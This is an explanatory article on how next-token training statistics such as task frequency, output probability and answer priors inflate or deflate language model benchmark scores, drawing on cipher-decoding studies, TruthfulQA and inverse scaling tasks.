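# Telling task competence apart from the statistics of next-word training in language model benchmark scores

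## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and what next-word training adds to it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, the *pretraining corpus*, then measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of test items with an agreed scoring method. People usually take a high score on an arithmetic benchmark as evidence that the model can do arithmetic. But training to predict text also makes the model favour whatever is common in the corpus, and some of the score may come from that. Predicting how the model will do on items unlike those in the test requires separating this effect from the model's ability to do arithmetic.

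The problem is easy to see with a *shift cipher*, which hides a message by moving every letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A shift of thirteen is called *rot-13*, and members of online puzzle forums use it to post hints that nobody will read by accident. Decoding it means moving each letter back thirteen places, whatever the message is about. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave rot-13 messages to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 decoded "First, she just posted to her Instagram story" without a mistake, but it turned "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" into "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". The first error replaces an unheard-of name with a real one. The second is harder to explain that way, since "Prophetic Users" is hardly likelier than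 "Copyright Users", but across the test set GPT-4 still decoded 51% of likely sentences correctly and only 13% of unlikely ones.

A person who decoded the Instagram message with pencil and paper would be able to decode the other one too. Most examiners would conclude after a single success that the person knew the rule, but it would have been a mistake to draw the same conclusion about GPT-4.

### What the next-token objective rewards

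Models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. At each point the model gives every token in the vocabulary a *conditional probability*, the probability that this token comes next given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out. For three tokens:

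P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Suppose each word in the text "Please sit down" is one token, and a model gives "Please" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "sit" 0.02 after "Please", and "down" 0.5 after "Please sit". The text has a probability of 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001. Such products shrink quickly as texts get longer, so researchers use the *log probability*, the logarithm of the probability, which turns the multiplication into a sum. With natural logarithms, the three terms are −4.61, −3.91 and −0.69, which add up to −9.21. Log probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the text is more likely.

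The *next-token objective* is the goal of giving high probability to the token that actually comes next. Its usual mathematical form is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the log probability with its sign reversed, summed or averaged over the tokens of the corpus:

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)] = 4.61 + 3.91 + 0.69 = 9.21

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this loss. If the text had been "Please sit sideways", and the model had assigned the last word a probability of 0.0001, the loss would have been 17.73, with the whole difference due to that one surprising word.

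The formula has no term for whether a statement is true or a calculation is correct. But a model can lower its loss by learning to calculate, because the corpus contains strings such as "17 + 34 =" and the right sum usually follows them. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the cipher study, credits much of the power of language models to this. A model can also lower its loss by learning that some numbers appear more often than others, and the objective does not distinguish between the two kinds of learning.

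If a model could represent any function, it would minimize its loss by copying the corpus's frequencies. If "Please sit" occurs 1,000 times and "down" follows it 500 times, the ideal prediction for "down" is 0.5. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested how close real models come to this ideal, using Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. Izzo measured the total variation distance between model and corpus, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree completely and 1 when they do not overlap. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the test strings, and agreement generally rose with model size and the amount of training. However, model and corpus differed widely on a long tail of strings. The sample deliberately mixed short and long, rare and frequent strings,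 so the one-fifth figure does not carry over to ordinary text.

The comparison is also limited for benchmarks because corpus frequencies exist only for strings that occur in the corpus, and a string of twenty or more tokens seldom occurs twice. A newly written test question therefore has no corpus frequency for the model to reproduce, and the model has to extend what it has learned from other text. It may do this through a general procedure, a bias toward familiar wording, or both.

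### Base models and what developers do to them next

Pythia is a family of *base models*, which have had only pretraining. A base model continues a text and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, does not answer the person who typed it, so it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question. Developers make an *instruction-tuned model* by training a base model further on instructions paired with good responses. They usually then apply preference tuning, which shifts the model towards the kind of response people chose when shown two.

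A *reasoning model* has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the result, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one reason the method is central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest arrangement, in which an automatic checker returns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model family in which several variants share one base model, including Think, which writes a thinking trace before its final answer.

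Training with a checker that rewards only correctness could weaken tendencies left over from pretraining, because an unlikely right answer earns as much reward as a likely one. But this training starts from the parameters that pretraining produced. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis because next-word prediction takes up far more of the training, and they conjectured that next-word prediction therefore does more to shape the model. They made that conjecture before reasoning models were common, and it needs to be tested again for each new kind of model.

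### From a score to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the usual inference from a benchmark score into parts. A benchmark's makers start with a phenomenon they want to measure, choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark's *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score supports the claim.

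The inference can fail unnoticed because of how the items were chosen. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how the model would do with larger ones. Of the 445 benchmarks in their review, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. They judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid when people treat its results as evidence of logical reasoning.

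*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the general capability. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe a milder assumption, often unstated, that better results on one task will carry over to similar tasks. Their counterexample is a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It may misjudge reviews of electric toothbrushes, because "runs for a long time" is praise for a toothbrush but may be a criticism of a film.

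The examiner wants to infer competence from the score. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations, where memory limits and lapses of attention interfere. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" may still know the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using developmental psychology as a guide. Babies drop their toys as if they don't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at a puppet-show object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. On Firestone's reading, they know about gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

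Applied to language models, *competence* means the underlying ability to carry out a task, and *performance* means what the model does on a given test, under that test's format and conditions. Researchers dispute whether language models have competence at all, but the distinction helps both sides separate two mistakes. One is to credit a model with an ability it lacks because it scored well, when similar scores can have different causes. The other, which concerns Firestone more, is to conclude from a poor score that a model lacks an ability when something in the test kept the model from showing it. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a base model that cannot reply in the format a test demands but gives the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong ones. It would fail if scored on its replies but pass if scored on its probabilities.

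### Which statistics, and what else can move a score

The term *training-objective statistics* here covers four properties of tasks and answers. McCoy and colleagues study three of them. The fourth, the option prior, arises in multiple-choice tests.

| Statistic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task frequency | How often examples of the task occur in the pretraining corpus | Rot-13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than the same cipher with a shift of twelve |
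| Output probability | How likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, leaving the question aside | When decoding, a sentence about an Instagram story against one about "Annathon" |
| Input probability | How likely the text given to the model is as a piece of text | When encoding, an everyday sentence to put into rot-13 against an odd one |
| Option prior | A model's preference for an answer option whatever the question says | A leaning towards option A in a multiple-choice version of the cipher test |

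Whether a text's probability counts as input or output probability depends on the direction of the task. In decoding, the scrambled letters are the input and the English sentence is the output. In encoding, the roles are reversed. McCoy and colleagues claim that some items are harder than others for a language model. This is weaker than claiming that the model cannot do them.

*Contamination* is a separate problem, in which the test items themselves, perhaps with their answers, were in the training text, so a model can score by recall. The usual defence is to write new items or keep some of them private, but this does not change the statistics in the table. A sentence written this morning can still be a very likely sentence, and rot-13 is still the common cipher. The two problems can overlap. Bean and colleagues count memory of partial answers and closely related text as a threat to validity,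 alongside copies of the items. In the cipher study, the likely sentences came from a published news site, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them in plain English, although probably not in rot-13.

When models score lower on new questions than on old ones, the cause is still uncertain. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, and they regard contamination as the likely reason. They may well be right, but new questions can also differ from the old ones in difficulty or in how familiar their wording is.

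Plain *item difficulty* is the extra work an item requires of anyone following the correct procedure. A coded message of forty letters gives both people and models more chances for error than one of ten. Two messages of equal length under the same shift require equal work, so a difference in accuracy between them needs another explanation. Standard analyses can miss that explanation. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, points out that a version with a single ability per model cannot detect whether that number combines several separate things. In such an analysis, an item that models fail because its answer is an improbable string would look like any other hard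 item.

The statistics of next-word training can raise or lower a benchmark score. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in two strings, one with 30 letters and one with 29, and it answered 30 both times. Because 30 is much more frequent than 29 in ordinary text, a bias toward the more common number would earn a mark on the first string and lose one on the second.

Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model's counting procedure reaches the right total for 60% of strings, and the model writes 30 whenever the procedure fails. It scores 100% on a test of 30-letter strings. On a test of 29-letter strings it scores 60%, provided it always reports the correct totals it reaches. If it instead replaces a quarter of those correct totals with 30, because 30 is the more common number, its score drops to 45%. The counting procedure is the same in every case,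 but an examiner who saw only the 100% score would overestimate its success rate by 40 points, and one who saw only the 45% score would underestimate it by 15.

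## Predicting from the training objective which items will be easier

A statistical explanation for a pattern in benchmark scores is much more convincing if the examiner works out from the next-token objective which items should be easier before looking at the scores. Afterward, an examiner can find such an explanation for almost any pattern. If a model counts 30-letter strings more accurately than 29-letter ones, the examiner can point out that 30 is the more common number. If the result had gone the other way, the examiner could have pointed out that shorter strings are easier to count.

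### Starting from the problem the model learned to solve

McCoy and colleagues call their version of this the *teleological approach*, after the Greek word for a goal. They take it from cognitive science and biology, where researchers often explain an animal's abilities by the problems it had to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so it should have a good spatial memory. It does better on tests of this than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds.

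What a language model learns depends on its training task (next-word prediction), its training distribution (internet text) and its architecture (a neural network). Neural networks learn statistical regularities, and with this task and this text, those are the regularities of word sequences on the internet. Exams written for people are a poor guide to where such a system will go wrong, because they leave out checks that people don't need, such as whether a child who can count to 30 can also count to 29.

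From this description McCoy and colleagues derive three predictions:

1. **Task frequency.** Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity.
2. **Output probability.** Models will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the rules of the task leave only one possible answer.
3. **Input probability.** Models will sometimes do better when the text they receive is likely, but this effect will be weaker and less regular.

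McCoy and colleagues tested all three predictions on eleven tasks and largely confirmed them. An examiner still needs the reasoning behind the predictions to know what to expect from an untested task. McCoy and colleagues concede that explanations based on purpose can be incomplete or misleading, as biologists have found, which is another reason to make the prediction before testing.

### Why a likely answer has an advantage when only one answer is right

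A rot-13 message has exactly one decoding, so it isn't obvious why it should matter whether the decoded sentence is ordinary English. The argument relies on Bayes' rule, a theorem about conditional probabilities:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The input is the coded message with its instruction, and the outputs are the candidate decodings. P(input) is the same for every candidate and cannot affect which of them comes out ahead, so for the purpose of ranking them:

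P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output) is the output probability, which statisticians call the *prior*. P(input | output) is the *likelihood*, which measures how well a candidate fits the coded message. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the likelihood would be zero for every wrong decoding, and multiplying by the prior would leave it at zero. But neural networks rarely produce a probability of exactly zero, so a wrong candidate with a high enough prior can end up more probable than the correct one.

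As an invented example, suppose the right decoding is an odd sentence with a prior of 10⁻⁹ and a likelihood of 0.9. A more ordinary sentence that differs by one word has a prior of 10⁻⁷ and a likelihood of 0.05.

Right sentence: 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

Wrong sentence: 0.05 × 10⁻⁷ = 5 × 10⁻⁹

The wrong sentence comes out more than 5 times as probable as the right one, although the coded message alone favours the right one by 18 to 1. If the model applied the cipher more exactly and gave the wrong sentence a likelihood of only 0.001, the wrong sentence's product would drop to 10⁻¹⁰ and the right sentence would be 9 times as probable. The two sentences are equally probable when the wrong one's likelihood is 0.009, because the right sentence's hundredfold advantage in likelihood then cancels its hundredfold disadvantage in the prior.

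The odds look quite different if the right decoding is itself an ordinary sentence, with a prior of 10⁻⁷:

| | Less exact model (wrong sentence's likelihood 0.05) | More exact model (wrong sentence's likelihood 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer is unlikely text (prior 10⁻⁹) | Wrong sentence wins, 5.6 to 1 | Right sentence wins, 9 to 1 |
| Right answer is likely text (prior 10⁻⁷) | Right sentence wins, 18 to 1 | Right sentence wins, 900 to 1 |

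The less exact model decodes the likely sentence correctly and gets the unlikely one wrong, even though it applies the same procedure to both with the same precision. On a test containing many sentences of both kinds, it would show a *probability gap*, meaning a difference in accuracy between items that need the same procedure but differ in output probability, input probability or task frequency. So a gap does not establish that a model has no procedure and merely guesses at familiar sentences, because a model that has the procedure but executes it imperfectly will also produce a gap.

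The more exact model gets both sentences right and shows no gap in accuracy, even though its margin on the unlikely sentence is a hundred times narrower. A gap can appear only when a model gets some items right and others wrong. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the models make a fair number of errors. They also tried two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, but these scored 0% on most tasks, so they could not show a trend.

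A model with no working procedure should make a different kind of mistake. Its likelihoods would be about equal for every candidate, so its answer would depend almost entirely on the prior, and it would write some very probable sentence unrelated to the message. McCoy and colleagues found errors like this with the rarely used shifts. One message, with a shift of ten, was about a professor who founded a university and a newspaper, and GPT-4 decoded it as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When GPT-4 turned "Annathon" into "Annabeth" under rot-13, by contrast, it got most of the sentence right. Wrong answers can therefore help an examiner tell a poorly executed procedure from a missing one, though a handful of errors isn't enough to be sure.

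The predictions about task frequency and input probability come from the likelihood term. A model trained on few examples of a task will have noisier likelihoods, which in the invented example could be the difference between 0.001 and 0.05. Rare inputs can also make likelihoods noisier. In training text about rot-13, the coded form of "time" will have appeared more often than the coded form of "emit". But neural networks usually perform well on new inputs that resemble old ones, and less well on new tasks. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected task frequency to matter regularly, and input probability to matter mainly where a model needs to have been trained on that particular input.

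Recalling the birthdays of public figures is one such case, since no procedure leads from a name to a date of birth. Input probability had a large effect on this task in all five models tested, but little or no effect on most of the other tasks. Rare names are therefore a serious concern in a test of factual recall, but a smaller one in a test of sorting words.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem a language model is trained on, and they expect the trained model to behave roughly as the rule implies. They do not claim that it computes a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them. A successful prediction would not show that next-word training in particular was the cause, because they expect sensitivity to output probability in any system that models the distribution of text, and sensitivity to task frequency in any system that learns from statistics.

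### When the likeliest answer is itself wrong

In the cipher example, the error comes from imperfect prediction. A model that perfectly predicted the correctly decoded text would get every message right, and the gap would disappear. But for some questions, people write the wrong answer so often that a model that is better at predicting their writing will be wrong more often.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of questions chosen to elicit *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that have a high likelihood on the training distribution. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest version, 500 times the size, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues contrast imitative falsehoods with errors such as GPT-3's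 answer of 14,812 for the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. Nothing in the corpus favours 14,812, so better learning should remove that mistake.

The benchmark has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, and in the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

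Part of that trend could be an artefact of the scoring. "No comment" counts as truthful, and the larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question. The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions is also a concern. They discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then used that experience to write 380 more. Models might fail questions selected this way because of odd phrasing rather than popular misconceptions.

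The *matched control* questions, which test whether phrasing explains the results, are the part of the study most worth copying. For each control, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words of a TruthfulQA question, keeping its form but turning it into plain trivia or common sense. An edit of this kind might replace the mirror with a dinner plate. If phrasing were the cause, larger models should have done worse on the controls too. Instead, truthfulness on the controls rose with model size in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores, and truthfulness on those questions also fell with size in the GPT-Neo/J models, although Lin and colleagues had not filtered any questions against them. They acknowledge that it is harder to rule out some weakness other than imitation that is connected with the meaning of the questions.

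A related group of tasks sets an instruction against a familiar piece of text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which models get worse as they grow. They attribute four of the eleven winning tasks to a *strong prior*, meaning that the model repeats what it absorbed in pretraining when the prompt requires something else. Three of the four offer two continuations and check which one the model finds more probable:

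| Task | Example | Right continuation | Familiar continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelt word "prios" | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |

People who checked samples of these items agreed with the official answer every time. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger in most families, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest. Instruction tuning did not reliably help, since some instruction-tuned families declined more steeply on Resisting Correction than the base models did. McKenzie and colleagues note one flaw in Memo Trap, which is that a model might pick "fonder"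 as part of a longer sentence that does end in "heavy".

Better text prediction should help models on these tasks but may not help on TruthfulQA. "Fonder" is usually the most likely ending for the proverb, but it is much less likely after a request for a sentence ending in "heavy". A model that made full use of the request would get the item right by predicting text alone. The mirror question in TruthfulQA includes no such request, so the superstition may remain the best prediction of what people write.

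### What later models do on these tests

The declines with size have not persisted. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that six of the eleven prize tasks reversed direction once the models were large enough. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the trend on every task either U-shaped or flat. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested three reasoning models of that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on the three strong-prior tasks in the table. On Resisting Correction, all three models improved as they reasoned for longer. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the OpenAI models stayed level. On Memo Trap, the OpenAI models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. These experiments varied the amount of reasoning rather than the size of the model, so they do not extend the earlier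 curves, but they show that the old ranking of hard and easy items no longer holds in general.

Results on TruthfulQA have changed in the same direction. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that the downward trend no longer holds even for base models. Evans, Chua and Lin judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. But base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from training after the next-token stage.

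Recent TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret because of how people wrote the answers. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with one offering two options per question. They argued that models had not been exploiting the flaw, since nearly all models scored higher on the new version. This is weak evidence, because guessing earns 50% with two options and at most 20% with the original five or six.

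The two-option version has a similar problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations, and it picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without the question. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because the true reply to a question about a misconception often contains a "no" or a "not". On their reduced set of 476 of the 790 pairs, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%. As evidence that a model has stopped repeating popular falsehoods, a high score on the full set is therefore weaker than it looks.

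An examiner can apply the reasoning behind these tests to a current model, but should expect different items to be hard. The examiner must also check whether a benchmark's answers can be guessed without doing the task before crediting the model with the improvement.

### Estimating how likely an answer is

Testing the predictions requires a number for the output probability. Researchers studying a commercial model usually have neither its training corpus nor its full set of probabilities, so they have to use a substitute.

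One substitute is the log probability that another model assigns to the answer. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can run. For whole sentences, they used GPT-2's log probability of the sentence. For single words, they placed the word in a neutral frame, *The word is "…"*, and subtracted the log probability of the frame's opening. If the log probability were −21 for the framed word and −12 for the opening alone, the word would get −9.

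GPT-2 was trained on different text and divides words into different tokens, so it may not rank answers in the same order as the model under test. Its ranking should be reliable for separating an ordinary sentence from the same words in scrambled order, but less reliable for ranking two ordinary sentences. Answer length is also a confound, because a raw comparison between a short answer and a long one mostly reflects their lengths. The neutral frame also leaves out the question, which the model under test has in its context when it answers. A number that is rare in ordinary text may be quite common after the words "How many letters".

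For short strings, researchers can instead estimate how common each one is by counting it in a corpus. McCoy and colleagues took the first million integers between 1 and 100 in C4, a public corpus of web text, and counted how often each number occurred. They also counted mentions of public figures' names in C4.

Task frequency is harder to count, because web pages seldom label an example with the name of the task. McCoy and colleagues instead counted phrases people use to mention a task. In C4, "in alphabetical order" occurs 95,492 times, about 150 times as often as "in reverse alphabetical order", which occurs 629 times. For numbers, "in descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order". From these counts, an examiner should predict a performance gap between the two directions when a model sorts words, and little or none when it sorts numbers.

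For the ciphers, they searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" and checked the results by hand, because ROT2 is also the name of a gene. They considered searching for coded words directly, but shifting "stop" back by one letter gives "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

McCoy and colleagues list several assumptions behind such counts. C4 has to resemble the models' undisclosed training text, and the chosen phrases have to be representative. The number of mentions of a task also has to track the number of worked examples, from which a model presumably learns more. The sorting counts are probably inaccurate for another reason, since people often alphabetize a list without mentioning it. An examiner can sometimes repeat the count in a second corpus. When McCoy and colleagues did this for four variants of Pig Latin, a word game, both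 corpora ranked the variants in the same order, but a 2003 survey of speakers had found a different favourite. The corpora are the better guide for models trained on web text, but the mismatch shows how much the ranking depends on the source.

Both methods estimate how common an answer is in text. Another method measures the tested model's own preference by giving it a question that contains no evidence for any answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, generated 200 strings of random letters, told the model that each was text encrypted with a shift cipher, and asked for the shift as a whole number from 0 to 25. A random string is no more likely under one shift than under another, so any consistent preference among the 26 answers has to come from the model.

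For each string they recorded the log probability of every answer and subtracted that of a reference answer, which gives a *log-ratio*. They treat the log-ratios as a sum of three terms:

observed log-ratio = the model's standing preference + evidence in the prompt + noise

With random strings the evidence term is zero, so the estimated preference is essentially the average log-ratio over the 200 prompts, pulled towards equal preferences, though less so with more prompts. For example, an average of 2.3 for a shift of three would mean that the model gives that shift about ten times the probability of the reference answer.

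All three models Cheng and colleagues tested had clear preferences for some shifts. The 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured a few low shifts, and the larger version put most weight on a single one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, spread its preferences more widely and gave more weight to high shifts. Because the models differ, one model's preferences may be a poor substitute for another's.

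The method measures the preference in the context of the actual question, which neither GPT-2 nor a corpus count can do. One way of dividing out an option prior in multiple-choice tests applies the same idea to answer letters. But the method needs a short, fixed list of answers and a neutral prompt, and few tasks offer both. For example, nobody can list every sentence that a coded message might contain. When Cheng and colleagues added evidence to artificial data, their method still recovered the preferences they had built in, but they had supplied it with the size of the evidence, which an examiner would not know for an ordinary question.

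The answers in the cipher experiment are also numbers, so a preference for 3 might come from Caesar's cipher or from 3 being a common number. Like McCoy and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues treat the recovered preferences as a summary of the model's behaviour and don't claim that the model stores a list of them.

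## Changing how likely the right answer is while the task stays the same

An examiner can test whether output probability affects a model's score by giving it sets of items that need the same procedure but differ in how likely the right answers are. The sets have to match in everything else that could affect the score, which is difficult because unlikely text also tends to contain rarer words, break into more tokens and stray from normal grammar.

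The cipher study by McCoy and colleagues is the best-documented attempt. Its 2023 preprint covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and describes in detail how the items were built. The 2024 journal version adds Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

### Building the matched sentences

*Matched items* are test items built to differ in one chosen property and to be alike in the others. McCoy and colleagues made three sets of 100 sentences in four steps:

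1. They downloaded the 50 newest articles from the news site Global Voices on 16 June 2023. The oldest was two weeks old, so the models were unlikely to have seen the text in training.
2. They ranked the sentences by their single most surprising token, as measured by GPT-2. They kept the first 100 that had no grammatical errors, no violence, death or sex, and no names except very common ones such as those of countries. This was the high-probability set.
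3. They used RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, to replace one token at a time. Each replacement had to have the same number of letters as the original, and the sentence had to keep its token count. They also excluded the likeliest candidates, which together made up 90% of the probability, and the least likely, which made up the last 5%. From about 20 versions of each sentence, they picked by hand the least likely one that was still grammatical. This was the medium-probability set.
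4. They shuffled the words of each medium-probability sentence to make the low-probability set. The first and last words stayed in place, so that capitals and full stops did not end up in odd positions.

For the decoding test, they put every sentence into rot-13. The averages below come from the preprint, with log probabilities from GPT-2.

| Set | Example of a right answer | Log probability of answer | Log probability of coded message | Tokens in answer | Tokens in coded message |
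|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −58.4 | −302.6 | 19.7 | 46.4 |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −86.3 | −304.5 | 19.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −144.5 | −306.9 | 19.7 | 46.8 |

All three sets average 98.7 characters. From the high set to the low set, the log probability of the answer falls by 86.1, while that of the coded message falls by only 4.3. An examiner should draw up a table like this before testing any model, to confirm that the intended property changed and the others changed little or not at all.

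The prompt explained the cipher and gave one worked example, "Stay here!", which also showed that capitals and punctuation carry over. A model got credit only if the whole sentence was right.

### Why the task needs one right answer and some wrong ones

Rot-13 is *deterministic*, meaning that the input fixes the answer, so choosing a more likely answer over the right one is a mistake. If McCoy and colleagues had asked for a translation or the next line of a story instead, several answers would have been acceptable, and choosing a likely one would have been reasonable.

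The model also has to get some items right and others wrong for a gap in accuracy to appear. Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on all three sets of coded sentences, so this result doesn't show whether output probability affects its accuracy.

Accuracy close to zero can be misleading about which inputs are harder for a model. When GPT-3.5 had to encode sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 2% on the high-probability set, 3% on the medium and 5% on the low, which suggests that unlikely sentences were easier. McCoy and colleagues then measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. The averages were 24.2, 24.0 and 38.5 respectively, so GPT-3.5's answers were furthest from correct on the least likely sentences. A measure that gives partial credit is worth reporting whenever accuracy is this low.

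### The results from 2023 and 2024

These are GPT-4's scores on the likeliest and least likely sets for each task:

| Task | What varied | Likely | Unlikely | Version that states the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% | Both |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | Answer | 97% | 53% | Both |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer and input | 83% | 2% | Both |
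| Turn Pig Latin into English | Answer | 83% | 28% | Preprint |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Answer | 76% | 67% | Preprint |
| Encode in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% | Both |

Both versions used the same June 2023 release of GPT-4, so their agreement on these figures is not a replication. The new evidence in the journal version comes from the other three models. Across five models and five tasks, output probability had a statistically significant effect in 23 of 25 cases. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on the cipher, where it got every answer wrong, and Claude 3 on the first-letters task, where the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

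The scores come from 2023 and 2024 models and are a poor guide to how accurate a current model would be. They also depended on how people accessed the model. McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was much better at reversing sentences in its chat interface than through the API they used for the experiments, although they did not test this systematically.

The gap of 38 points on rot-13 also looks larger than the underlying difference in skill, because one wrong token makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 97% of the time will get 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of 20-token sentences right. At 90% per token, it will get only 12% right. So a difference of about seven points per token would be enough to produce the gap. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation is a useful check on any benchmark that requires long exact answers.

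McCoy and colleagues found the same effect with numbers. They asked models to count lists of 1 to 100 words, and measured how accuracy correlated with the correct number's size and with its frequency in web text. The rank correlation was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size for GPT-4, and 0.85 and 0.66 for Claude 3. Frequency was the better predictor for all five models except Llama 3.

Because small numbers are also common, a second test held size constant. It compared each of twelve numbers that are at least twice as common as their neighbours, such as 30 and 75, with the numbers one and two places away on either side. The common and rare numbers therefore had the same average size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much more accurate on the common ones.

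### Separating the answer from the question

Changing the answer in the cipher test always changes the coded message given to the model. McCoy and colleagues checked that GPT-2 assigned about the same low probability to the coded messages in all three sets. But GPT-2 gives nearly all rot-13 text a very low probability, and GPT-4 has probably had more training on such text. A sentence of common words might be easier for GPT-4 to decode because the coded forms of those words are familiar, rather than because the answer is likely English.

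The three sets help separate these explanations. The medium and low sets contain the same words in a different order, so their coded words are also the same. For both GPT models, accuracy rose with output probability across the sets, including from low to medium, so familiar coded words cannot explain the whole gap. They could still explain much of the difference between the high and medium sets, whose words differ.

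Another experiment in the preprint comes closer to isolating the effect of the answer's probability. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each high-probability sentence to a similar but implausible one. In "Well, if they don't come, so be it", for example, "come" became "code". The coded messages for these two sentences differ by one letter. Both GPT models wrote the likely word more often than the right one. In other sentences, GPT-4 changed "otters" to "others" and "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own".

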